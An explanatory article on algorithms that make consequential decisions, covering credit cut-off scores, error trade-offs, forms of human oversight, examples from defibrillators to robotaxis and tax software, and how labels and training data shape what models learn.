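# Letting tested algorithms make consequential decisions: examples, human oversight, quality control and training data

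## What it means to let an algorithm decide

An automated decision is one that software makes and puts into effect without a person judging the case. Organisations use fully or almost fully automated decisions to approve credit, assess benefit claims, sift job applicants and diagnose illness. The software can be a large statistical model or a few lines of arithmetic.

Consumer credit shows the parts clearly, because lenders have scored applicants for decades and bank supervisors have written down how they do it.

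### From an application to a refusal

Suppose a woman applies online for a credit card. She enters her income, her housing and how long she has held her job. The lender adds her file from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment histories. These are the input data. A scorecard assigns points to each entry and adds them up.

The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks, describes how lenders build a scorecard in *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of its manual for bank examiners whose text dates from March 2007. The modeller takes a sample of past applications, normally at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. Somebody has to define "bad", which for ordinary borrowers usually includes payments 90 days late and debts the bank has written off. The recorded answer for each past case, here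 "good" or "bad", is its label, and the model learns to predict it. Analysts then narrow the characteristics, which may number in the hundreds, to a small group of good predictors and assign points to each possible answer.

The total is a score, and on its own it does little more than rank people by risk. Lenders calibrate it against past results to estimate the chance of default. To turn it into a decision, they also need a threshold, the score at which the system switches from one action to another. Lenders call theirs a cut-off score. If the applicant scores 612 and the cut-off is 620, the software refuses her. Managers, rather than the model, choose the cut-off, and according to the FDIC they weigh the revenue from extra approvals against the cost of extra bad accounts. Some lenders also set a band of scores within which a person reviews the application. This is a form of escalation,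 which means passing a case from the algorithm to a person under a rule fixed beforehand.

### What the threshold trades

Take an invented lender with 1,000 applicants, of whom 50 would default and 950 would repay. Its system refuses 40 of the 50 and 95 of the 950. A "positive" in this vocabulary is a case the system flags or acts against. The 95 good payers it turns away are therefore false positives, cases it should have left alone. The 10 defaulters it approves are false negatives, cases it let pass and should have flagged. (A real lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can only estimate the 95.)

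The system catches 80 percent of defaulters and wrongly refuses only 10 percent of good payers. Yet about 70 percent of the people it refuses, 95 out of 135, would have repaid. Good payers outnumber defaulters nineteen to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrong refusals. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. The system gets 895 cases right, while a lender that approved everybody would get 950 right but take all 50 losses.

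In this example, the managers move the cut-off but don't change the model. Each default costs the lender $5,000, and each good customer it turns away costs it $500 in lost profit.

| Cut-off | Defaulters approved (false negatives) | Good payers refused (false positives) | Cost to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 20 | 38 | $119,000 |
| Original | 10 | 95 | $97,500 |
| Higher | 5 | 190 | $120,000 |

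Moving a given model's threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, though a better model could reduce both. At these costs, the original cut-off is the cheapest of the three. If a default costs $10,000, the higher cut-off is the cheapest by a small margin. If the lender instead counts each wrong refusal as a $1,500 cost, because the person refused also loses something, the lower cut-off is the cheapest by a large margin.

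In general, refusing an applicant is cheaper than approving one when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × R, where p is the applicant's chance of default, D is the cost of a default and R is the cost of refusing a good payer. This is true when p is above R / (R + D). If R is $500 and D is $5,000, that threshold is about 9 percent; if R is $1,500, it rises to about 23 percent. Past accounts can help to estimate p, but they cannot settle R, because it depends on whose losses the lender agrees to count, a choice people have made, knowingly or not, before the first application arrives.

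### Written rules and learned models

The score in this example comes from data, while the cut-off is a rule somebody wrote. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish three kinds of automation by where the rule comes from. In the first, programmers translate an existing policy into code, as when a benefits agency automates its eligibility rules. In the second, machine learning copies people's past informal judgements, and their example is an essay grader that reproduces the marks of human graders. In the third, a system learns a rule from outcomes, as when a lender uses the repayment histories of earlier borrowers.

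All of these can produce automated decisions, and the first needs no AI at all. They fail in different ways. A programmer can mistranslate a policy or fill a gap in it with their own guess. A form can also lack a field for the fact that matters. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan mention a system for assessing whether sick people qualified for a state-provided caregiver. It asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for an amputee. A careful reader could have found that flaw in the questionnaire. Reading is rarely enough to find the flaws in a model learned from data, so somebody has to run it on cases with known answers.

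### What "tested" covers

A tested algorithm here means a fixed version of a system, including its threshold, whose performance somebody has measured on a stated population. The measurement needs a reference standard, which is the best available judgement of the right answer in each case. For the invented lender, the test would show that this version, with this threshold, approved 10 of 50 defaulters and refused 95 of 950 good payers among last year's applicants. If the lender retrains the model, changes the threshold or starts taking customers from another country, those figures no longer describe the system as it is used.

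*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) makes this point for medicine, where patients differ between hospitals, staff measure things differently, and both change over time. One of its examples is EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, EuroSCORE ranked patients about as well at the end as at the start, but it increasingly overestimated their risk. At first the average estimate was 5.6 percent and 4.1 percent of patients died; by the end the estimate was 7.6 percent and 2.8 percent died. If a hospital had set a threshold at 7 percent, its average patient would have crossed it while surgery was getting safer. Such a difference between the cases a system now handles and those used to train and test it is called distribution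 shift.

Regulators' expectations for models also change. In 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and a third US bank regulator replaced guidance from 2011 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The OCC says the new text leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are novel and changing fast.

### Where the person stands

Organisations involve people in such systems in three ways. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. In the third arrangement, no one follows individual cases, though staff may study the results later.

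The first two, human in the loop and human on the loop, differ in what the machine does by default. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) frame this as a design question about whether the machine acts unless somebody halts it or needs a positive instruction. If the loan officer goes home early, a lender with a human in the loop sends no more letters that afternoon, while a lender with a human on the loop still sends all of them.

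Wilson and colleagues also object that the phrase "human in the loop" gives no assurance, since a typical definition requires only human input "at some level". They want readers to ask what effect the person has on decisions and whether there is evidence of it. In the loan example, the officer has a hard job improving on the system, because she must find good payers among the 135 refusals, where they are the majority, or find the 10 defaulters among the 865 approvals. If she never overrides the algorithm, meaning she never replaces its decision with a different one, the lender's results are exactly what they would be without her.

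### Advice that decides

Many public bodies describe their systems as advisory. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool that sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers gave more scrutiny to those rated higher risk. Two civil society organisations challenged the tool as discriminatory. The Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them" (Palmiotto, 2024, *When Is a Decision Automated?*). In August 2020, before a court could hear the case, the Home Office promised to stop using the tool, so no court ruled on that defence.

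Even if the defence is accurate, the tool could shape the result without issuing a refusal. Two applicants with the same papers but different passports could face different examinations, and a closer examination turns up more reasons to refuse. Palmiotto argues that systems like this can violate fundamental rights even when a person makes the final decision. EU data protection law ties particular safeguards to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so those safeguards may not cover such systems.

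A system can also decide because people adopt its answer. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which rated suspects as low, moderate or high risk for reoffending. Officers still made the final decision between custody and rehabilitation, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and borrows the term "quasi-automation" for the arrangement. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it wants the organisation to treat the system as if it were acting alone.

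That presumption seems sensible, though the Durham evidence is thin. The EDPS does not report how often officers departed from the score. Even frequent agreement would not prove deference, since an officer who judged every case independently would often agree with a good model. A better test is how often people correct the system when it is wrong. The system is advising them if they correct a useful share of its errors, but it is deciding if they accept its errors as often as its correct answers, even when the decision is formally theirs.

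### Why people delegated in the first place

The argument for handing such judgements to a formula predates computers. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled in Illinois. He listed 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable in each case. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) compares this count with the judgements of three prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided.

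Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered about 20 such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. By "clinical" he meant any judgement an expert forms in the head. The formula was at least as accurate as the expert in all but one study, and a later correction made that one a tie. In one early comparison, from 1943, counsellors predicted college freshmen's grades from an interview and a thick file on each student. An equation that used only an aptitude score and high school grades was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

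*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later tested the pattern on a much larger scale, pooling 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Each study included both human and mechanical predictions about the same people. The experts always had at least the same information as the formula, and in most studies they had more. The team counted a result as decisive only if the median difference in accuracy within a study, measured on a common scale, was larger than the gap between hit rates of 60 and 50 percent. The formula was decisively more accurate in 64 studies and the experts in 8, while the other 64 were roughly level. On average the formula was about 10 percent more accurate. Experience and training made little difference to how the experts fared, and the 8 studies in which they did better had nothing obvious in common.

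Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that the contest is close to rigged in favor of statistical methods. Among people with identical recorded data, some share q will go on to default. A method that uses only those data must give all of them the same prediction. If methods are scored by their average result, the best prediction depends only on q and the scoring rule. Under squared error, for instance, the best prediction is q itself. Statistical methods are designed to estimate q from past cases.

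The proof explains a good deal but not everything, because it assumes that both sides have the same data, and Grove's experts usually had more. Meehl imagined a table that gives a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema on Friday, and an observer who knows that the professor has just broken his leg. That observer should predict better than the table. In the pooled studies, such decisive facts were evidently too rare to put the experts ahead, or the experts saw too many that weren't there. Meehl proposed counting how often experts are right when they insist that a case is different, and a lender could do the same with its overrides.

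The result has limits as a case for deployment. Nearly half the studies were ties, which Grove and Meehl count in the formula's favour because it is generally cheaper. The studies scored predictions, so they don't show where to set a threshold or how a wrong refusal affects someone. They compared experts with formulas and did not rank the three arrangements of person and machine. The team also excluded comparisons in which experts could reserve judgement on hard cases while the formula had to answer them all. This made the contest fair but removed the evidence most relevant to escalation.

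An average over 136 studies also doesn't show that any particular product works well. Recht points out that a statistical rule can have too few inputs, too many or useless ones, and that Meehl's conclusion covers only questions with a short list of possible answers and data a machine can read. Rules also become less accurate as the population changes, so technology companies retrain theirs constantly. Medical risk assessments stop working well within years but may stay the same for decades.

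## Decisions already made without a person

Most of the comparisons that Meehl and Grove collected tested predictions without acting on them. But organisations have for decades let software carry out its own decisions, in settings as different as devices implanted in patients' chests and national tax offices. What the software may do and who can stop it vary a great deal.

### Implantable defibrillators

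In ventricular fibrillation the heart quivers instead of pumping, and the person loses consciousness within seconds. Without a shock, the chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10 percent each minute. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a battery-powered device that doctors place under the skin near the collarbone, usually with a wire leading into the heart. Doctors first implanted one in a patient in 1980.

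The device reads the heart's electrical signal, measures the time between beats and compares the rate with thresholds that a cardiologist has programmed. If enough recent beats are too fast, for example 30 of the last 40, it classes the rhythm as dangerous. Exercise and disorders of the heart's upper chambers also raise the rate, so at moderately high rates the device runs further checks, such as whether the rhythm began suddenly and whether each beat has the electrical shape of a normal one. It can then try a short burst of rapid pacing, which is usually painless, or charge for several seconds and give a shock. Many devices check the rhythm again after charging and cancel the shock if the heart has recovered.

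An ICD can choose only among the treatments that the cardiologist has switched on. The patient has no button to refuse a shock, but a clinician can suspend shocks on most models by holding a magnet over the device. A false negative can be fatal, and a false positive gives a painful shock, often to somebody who is fully awake. A common cause of false positives is a broken wire, because the device can count the wire's electrical noise as heartbeats.

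How well an ICD works depends heavily on the heart rate at which it begins treatment. In the MADIT-RIT trial, which Moss and colleagues published in 2012, doctors gave 1,500 patients ICDs with different settings. Some devices began treatment at 170 beats a minute, the usual practice at the time, and others only at 200. The higher threshold cut the risk of a first unnecessary treatment by about four fifths and the risk of death by about half. Many of the rhythms between 170 and 200 evidently needed no treatment. ICDs remain a standard treatment for people at high risk of sudden cardiac death. A world survey by Mond and Proclemer counted about 328,000 ICD implants in 2009, including replacements.

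### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. To prevent them, the US Air Force uses the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over the controls for a few seconds.

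Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes how the system uses the aircraft's position and motion, a model of its performance and a digital map of the terrain to calculate whether a collision is imminent. If so, the system rolls the aircraft until the wings are level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It does this at the last instant without any action from the pilot, who can override it.

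The system activates late by design, because fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose, and pulling up early would spoil their manoeuvres and tempt them to switch it off. Air Combat Command, the part of the Air Force that runs its fighters, requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. By then nobody has time to approve its manoeuvre. The pilot is formally on the loop, with the power to override the system, but the system matters most when the pilot is in no state to use that power. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness under high acceleration in an F-16 and survived because the system pulled the aircraft up.

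Auto GCAS does not control the route, the weapons or the landing, and it protects only against collisions with the ground. Weber describes a companion system for collisions in the air. If the map or the position is wrong, Auto GCAS could pull up too late or unnecessarily. An automatic manoeuvre can also cause a crash. The EDPS cites the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with software that adjusted the stabiliser and sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots had little information about the software and inadequate training, and they struggled to override it in an emergency. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

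The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Each "save" assumes that the pilot would not have recovered in time, which is harder to check for a pilot who was awake than for an unconscious trainee. The laboratory, which helped develop the system, also estimates that it can prevent 98 percent of these F-16 accidents. F-35s have carried the system since 2019, and Weber expects it to protect more than 3,200 of them eventually. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* shows that technicians were still servicing it on F-16s in March 2026.

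### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi continuously decides how to steer, when to brake and how fast to go. Waymo's cars use cameras, radar, detailed maps and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Tesla relies mainly on cameras. The software identifies objects, predicts where they will move and plans a path, many times a second. It may choose any manoeuvre on the way to the passenger's destination, but the company decides where and in what weather it may drive.

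Waymo has the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States, with about 4,000 cars in October 2026, and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). Its target for the end of 2026 is 8,000 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026). The service was open to riders in 14 cities by September (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). California's figures for that month show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides, or about 51,000 a day. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026), Hubbard analyses these figures and notes that the cars carried no passenger for nearly half their miles.

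Tesla's numbers are harder to interpret. On 17 November 2026 the Texas register listed 1,507 driverless Teslas and 1,321 Waymos, according to the Chinese technology news report *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (IT之家, 2026). A registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers. Tesla long kept safety monitors in its cars, and *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported signs only in August that the Austin fleet was running without them. In December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, against more than 200 million for Waymo, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether Tesla's total included supervised driving. About half of the driverless Teslas registered in Texas are Cybercabs, which have no pedals or steering wheel, so nobody inside can take over.

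In China, Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026 and aims to have 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its quarterly stock exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Its rival WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, as 虎嗅网's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026) reports. The search company Baidu runs Apollo Go, which reached 30 cities by October and covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, according to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026). Apollo Go is still testing in London and Hong Kong, so it probably doesn't offer a commercial service in all 30 cities.

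#### What the remote staff control

These companies employ people who help the cars remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's staff do not watch the cars continuously. When the software cannot resolve a situation, it sends a question to a remote worker and can use or reject the answer. Waymo's remote staff do not steer, but The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some in the US can go beyond advice by prompting a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour to clear a traffic lane. Waymo told a senator that this had never happened outside training.

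Tesla gives its staff more power, letting them take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. The company told this to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven US operators of self-driving vehicles.

None of the seven companies would tell the senator how often remote staff intervene, but Waymo's figures put an upper limit on the average time its staff could spend on each ride. In February 2026 it had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, and its cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy workers on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, which is less than two minutes per ride even if they are never idle, so they can't be secretly driving the cars. But a few seconds of advice at a difficult junction may still decide whether a ride is safe, so time per ride is a poor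 measure of how much the cars depend on remote staff.

When the car has to request help, a person can provide it only if the software detects the need, and the EDPS warns that automated systems often cannot judge the limits of their own abilities. The remote worker's advice can also be wrong. All seven companies assured Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous guidance, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

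If the connection fails, the cars typically pull over and wait. Passengers can ask a Waymo to pull over, and regulators can stop a whole fleet. In 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's competitor Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Some failures happen without warning. In April 2026 a Waymo in Texas drove into flood water, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026), and the company recalled its cars.

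### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Early treatment prevents much of the blindness this causes, but patients often notice no symptoms until the damage is advanced, so doctors recommend regular eye examinations. About half of Americans with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

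In April 2018, after a trial in primary care clinics, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the images. Its maker now sells it as LumineticsCore. A clinic staff member, who needs no experience in eye care, takes two photographs of each eye with a specified camera. The software checks the quality of the photographs and, if they are good enough, reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that the patient does not and should return for screening in 12 months.

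The authorisation covers only adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The FDA warned against using the device on patients with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, or on pregnant women, in whom the disease can progress quickly. The software does not screen for glaucoma or choose a treatment. A doctor who distrusts a negative result can refer the patient anyway. If the photographs are too poor, staff take new ones, and if those are also too poor, the patient goes to a specialist. A false positive leads to an unnecessary appointment, while a false negative can leave the disease untreated for a year or more.

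Other companies have since won authorisation for similar products, but use grew slowly. Some 38 million Americans have diabetes, but Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 US insurance claims for this kind of test between 2018 and mid-2023.

### Card payments and consumer credit

When someone taps a card in a shop, the terminal sends the amount, the merchant and the time to the bank that issued the card. Fraud software compares the payment with the card's history and with known patterns of fraud, and produces a risk score. Visa, which runs one of the largest card networks, said in 2019 that its scoring system examines more than 500 attributes in about a millisecond. The bank declines payments that score above a threshold it sets. If the bank's system is down, the network can approve or decline payments for it under rules agreed beforehand.

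The software may refuse one payment or block the card. It does not settle who bears the loss when a fraudulent payment goes through, and US law limits a credit card holder's share to $50. The cardholder can undo many false positives by answering a text message and tapping again, but this doesn't help somebody stranded at a petrol station with no signal. Visa processed more than 250 billion transactions in its 2025 financial year, about 8,000 a second.

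Credit decisions use similar arithmetic but last much longer. The software scores the application and the credit file as the FDIC describes, and often sets a credit limit and an interest rate too. US law bars lenders from basing the decision on race, religion or sex, and requires them to give refused applicants the main reasons, either with the refusal or on request. Staff can override the result, and some lenders reconsider an application if the applicant calls.

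Upstart, a US online lending company, reported in 2025 that about nine in ten of its loans went from the first enquiry to payment with no human involvement. That figure covers only loans people received, so it doesn't show how many applicants the software turned away or whether a person looked at their cases.

### Online posts

Large platforms use software to remove most prohibited material. For known material, such as images of child sexual abuse, the software turns each upload into a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of images that people have already identified. For new material, a model trained on moderators' past decisions estimates how likely a post is to break each rule. The software usually removes the post if that likelihood is very high and sends less certain cases to moderators.

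TikTok removed about 211 million videos in the first quarter of 2025, or roughly 1 percent of uploads. Automation made about 184 million of those removals. The company later reinstated around 7.5 million videos, or 3.6 percent of all removals. That percentage isn't an error rate, because many users never appeal and a second review can also be wrong.

Moderation software may hide a post, limit its spread or suspend an account, depending on the platform's policy, but it cannot act on the same post elsewhere on the internet. When the software misses something, other users can report it, though some will already have seen it. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain a removal to the user and forbids them from deciding complaints by automated means alone. If a person later restores a post, it has still lost the audience it would have had on the day of an election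 or a protest.

### Income tax in Finland

Finnish employers report each wage payment to a national register. Banks, pension funds and other bodies report further income and deductions. The Tax Administration's software combines these data, calculates the tax and produces a pre-filled return. About five million people receive one each spring. Anyone who finds the return correct doesn't need to reply, and the assessment then takes effect, in routine cases without an official looking at it.

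The calculation follows written rules that programmers have translated into code. Since 2023, Finnish law has allowed a public authority to automate a decision only if the case needs no individual discretion or an official has already exercised that discretion. The authority must also set the processing rules in advance, which excludes a model that learns its own rule from past cases. The law followed criticism by a deputy parliamentary ombudsman, who found in 2019 that the automated tax decisions lacked a proper legal basis.

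A taxpayer can correct the return before the deadline or ask for an adjustment within about three years. A human official must decide that request, and an overcharged taxpayer gets the money back with interest. The main weakness is the incoming data. If an employer reports the wrong wage, software that works correctly will still calculate the wrong tax, and the person most likely to notice is the taxpayer, who may not read the letter. The EDPS wants benefit systems to send a case to an official when records conflict, for instance when the income on file differs from what the claimant declared. Such a rule would not catch an error that every record repeats.

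### How the systems compare

Card payments and credit have separate rows in the table because they differ in almost every column.

| System | Time available to decide | Can someone reverse it? | Does the right answer become known? | Where people remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implantable defibrillator | Seconds | No | Usually, from the heart signal the device stores | Cardiologists set thresholds and read recordings |
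| Ground collision avoidance | An instant | The pull-up, yes; a crash, no | A missed collision is obvious; an unnecessary pull-up may not be | The pilot flies and can override |
| Driverless taxi | Fractions of a second; longer once stopped | A wrong turn, yes; an injury, no | After crashes, usually; after near misses, often not | Remote staff advise; passengers can ask for a stop |
| Retinopathy screening | Days or weeks | Usually, unless sight is lost first | After a referral, yes; after a negative result, only at a later examination | Clinic staff take photographs; specialists examine and treat |
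| Card-fraud blocking | About a second | Usually, within minutes | If the cardholder responds or disputes a payment | Fraud teams and dispute staff |
| Consumer credit | Seconds online, though days would do | Partly | For approved loans only | Staff handle borderline cases and complaints |
| Online content removal | Seconds to days | The post, yes; the lost audience, no | Only as another person's judgement | Moderators take uncertain cases and appeals |
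| Finnish income tax | Weeks | Yes, with interest | If someone supplies the missing facts | Officials exercise discretion and decide adjustments |

The defibrillator and the fighter aircraft act without a person's approval because there is no time to get it. No cardiologist could read the signal and approve a shock before the patient collapsed, and an unconscious pilot can't approve anything. People make their choices beforehand, when they set thresholds and decide which actions the machine may take. Nobody can reverse the worst errors, so an appeal afterwards is useless and good outcomes depend almost entirely on the quality of those settings.

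Driverless taxis are a less clear case, because a driver in the front seat could act in time, as drivers do every day. Companies remove the driver because a driver costs money and because they believe the software is safer. Once the seat is empty, nobody else can take over in an emergency. The median one-way delay between a Waymo car and the company's overseas staff is 250 milliseconds. If the reply takes as long, a car at 30 miles an hour travels nearly 7 metres before any instruction arrives, not counting the person's reaction time. Remote help therefore suits a stopped car whose software can't interpret a roadworks sign, but it is too slow when a child runs in front of a moving car.

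Decisions about card payments, posts and tax returns are automated because there are so many that having people make them all would cost too much. If moderators spent 30 seconds on each video, TikTok would need about 240,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day to check every upload in early 2025. Checking only the videos its software removed would take about 2,100, which is possible for a firm of its size. TikTok therefore needs software to find the suspicious 1 percent of videos, but it chooses to let the software remove them without a moderator. Lenders also choose to automate consumer credit decisions, since an applicant could wait a day for an answer, and Uber chooses to automate suspensions of drivers' accounts.

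Retinopathy screening was automated because specialists were scarce where the patients were, and the same reason supports Utah's pilot of automated prescription renewals. Patients don't need screening results within a second, so a specialist elsewhere could read the photographs. England has long had a national screening programme in which trained graders, most of whom are not doctors, read them. A shortage of experts can therefore justify using a machine in one health system and be much less pressing in another.

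Whichever of these reasons applies, some errors are easier to discover than others, as the column on right answers shows. If a defibrillator shocks a healthy rhythm, there is a recording of it, and if a bank approves a fraudulent payment, it hears from the cardholder. But a patient with a wrong negative result goes home for a year, and nothing in the clinic's records indicates a mistake.

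## Training data and what the algorithm learns from it

Such a mistake can also spread to other software. If the clinic later gives its records to a company that trains screening software, this patient's file will show an eye without disease, and the new model will learn that eyes like hers are healthy. Errors and gaps in past records carry over into the models trained on them. Organizations usually keep these records for other purposes, such as billing an insurer or scheduling court hearings.

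### From records to a rule

In New York City bail cases, for example, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained a model to predict which defendants would miss a court date if released. Under state law, this was the only risk judges were supposed to consider.

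The researchers started with 1,460,462 cases from 2008 to 2013 and kept 758,027. In most of the others, the police had released the person with a ticket or the court had closed the case at the first hearing, so no judge made a bail decision. The remaining cases are the right training data for a tool that advises at bail hearings. If the police used the same tool to decide whom to hold at the station, it would be applied to many people unlike those in its training data.

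The dataset had one row for each remaining defendant, with about fifty entries such as age, the current charge and earlier missed court dates. It gave details of only the most serious charge and did not include how the defendant behaved in the courtroom, which the judge could see.

An entry can also carry information that its name doesn't suggest. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were all significant predictors. None of these is relevant to stroke, but all are signs that a person uses a lot of health care. Someone who rarely sees a doctor has few such entries, so the model may work less well for them.

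The label was whether the defendant missed a court date, and software searched for combinations of entries that predicted it. The team used 80 percent of its working data for training and held back the rest, 110,938 cases, to check that the model had found general patterns rather than memorised individual files. This is standard practice and works for that purpose. But the held-back cases come from the same records, so they share any flaw in the training data, such as a poor label or a missing group, and the check does not detect it.

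### Proxy labels

Organisations often have no record of what they want to predict, so developers use a similar measure that has been recorded, called a proxy label. The best-known example comes from US hospitals, which run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, and hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most.

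*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compares patients' diagnoses and laboratory results with the scores that one widely used product gave them between 2013 and 2015. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

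Among patients scoring at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score. The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, and it did so accurately and without using race. In the top 5 percent of scores, those costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

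Costs did not accurately reflect patients' needs. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including difficulty in getting to a doctor, distrust and discrimination. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicted costs correctly would rank Black patients as healthier than they were.

The team simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the group above the threshold from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The increase comes from the simulation, not from a model, and measures how far the ranking was from one that treated equally sick people alike.

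The team then trained three models of its own on the same kind of data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
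| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the algorithm to predict chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients it selected. The selected patients also accounted for less of the spending, so a hospital that only wanted to save money would have some reason to prefer the old label. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice and that much of the industry made it. When they contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. A label that combined health and cost reduced the manufacturer's measure of the bias by 84 percent.

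*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity test would have missed this fault, because it would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity. The researchers who found the fault did so by comparing the scores with a measure of need other than the label. Their measure may understate the gap, because a condition appears in the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it, and the Black patients made fewer outpatient visits.

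Results from the bail data are just as sensitive to the choice of label. In simulation, a model trained to predict missed court dates would have cut rearrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3 percent at the same release rate, while a model trained on those rearrests would have cut them by 57.3 percent. Rearrest is also a proxy, since it depends partly on how closely the police watch a neighbourhood.

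### Outcomes that nobody saw

A better label doesn't help when many cases have no label, as with the applicants a lender refuses. The invented lender was right about 855 of the 865 people it approved, or 98.8 percent, and it can check only those accounts. Across all 1,000 applicants, its accuracy was only 89.5 percent because it refused 95 people who would have repaid, but its records don't show that they would have.

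*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains when a lender may be able to fill this gap. If the lender made every past decision from recorded data alone, refused applicants differ from accepted ones only in ways the model has data on, and the model may be able to extrapolate to them. If staff also used facts outside the data, extrapolation can fail badly. The paper's example is a lender whose staff reject applicants with a court judgment for debt, which the scorecard doesn't include. The accepted customers then look safer than the applicants as a whole, for a reason that isn't in the data.

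One common remedy, reject inference, uses a model to guess how refused applicants would have behaved and adds the guesses to the training data. Kozodoi and colleagues could test it properly because they had a rare sample of loans approved at random. Reject inference improved predictions only modestly. Correcting the estimate of the model's accuracy was more useful. They calculate that a lender could raise its profit by about 8 percent by using the corrected estimate to decide how many applicants to accept.

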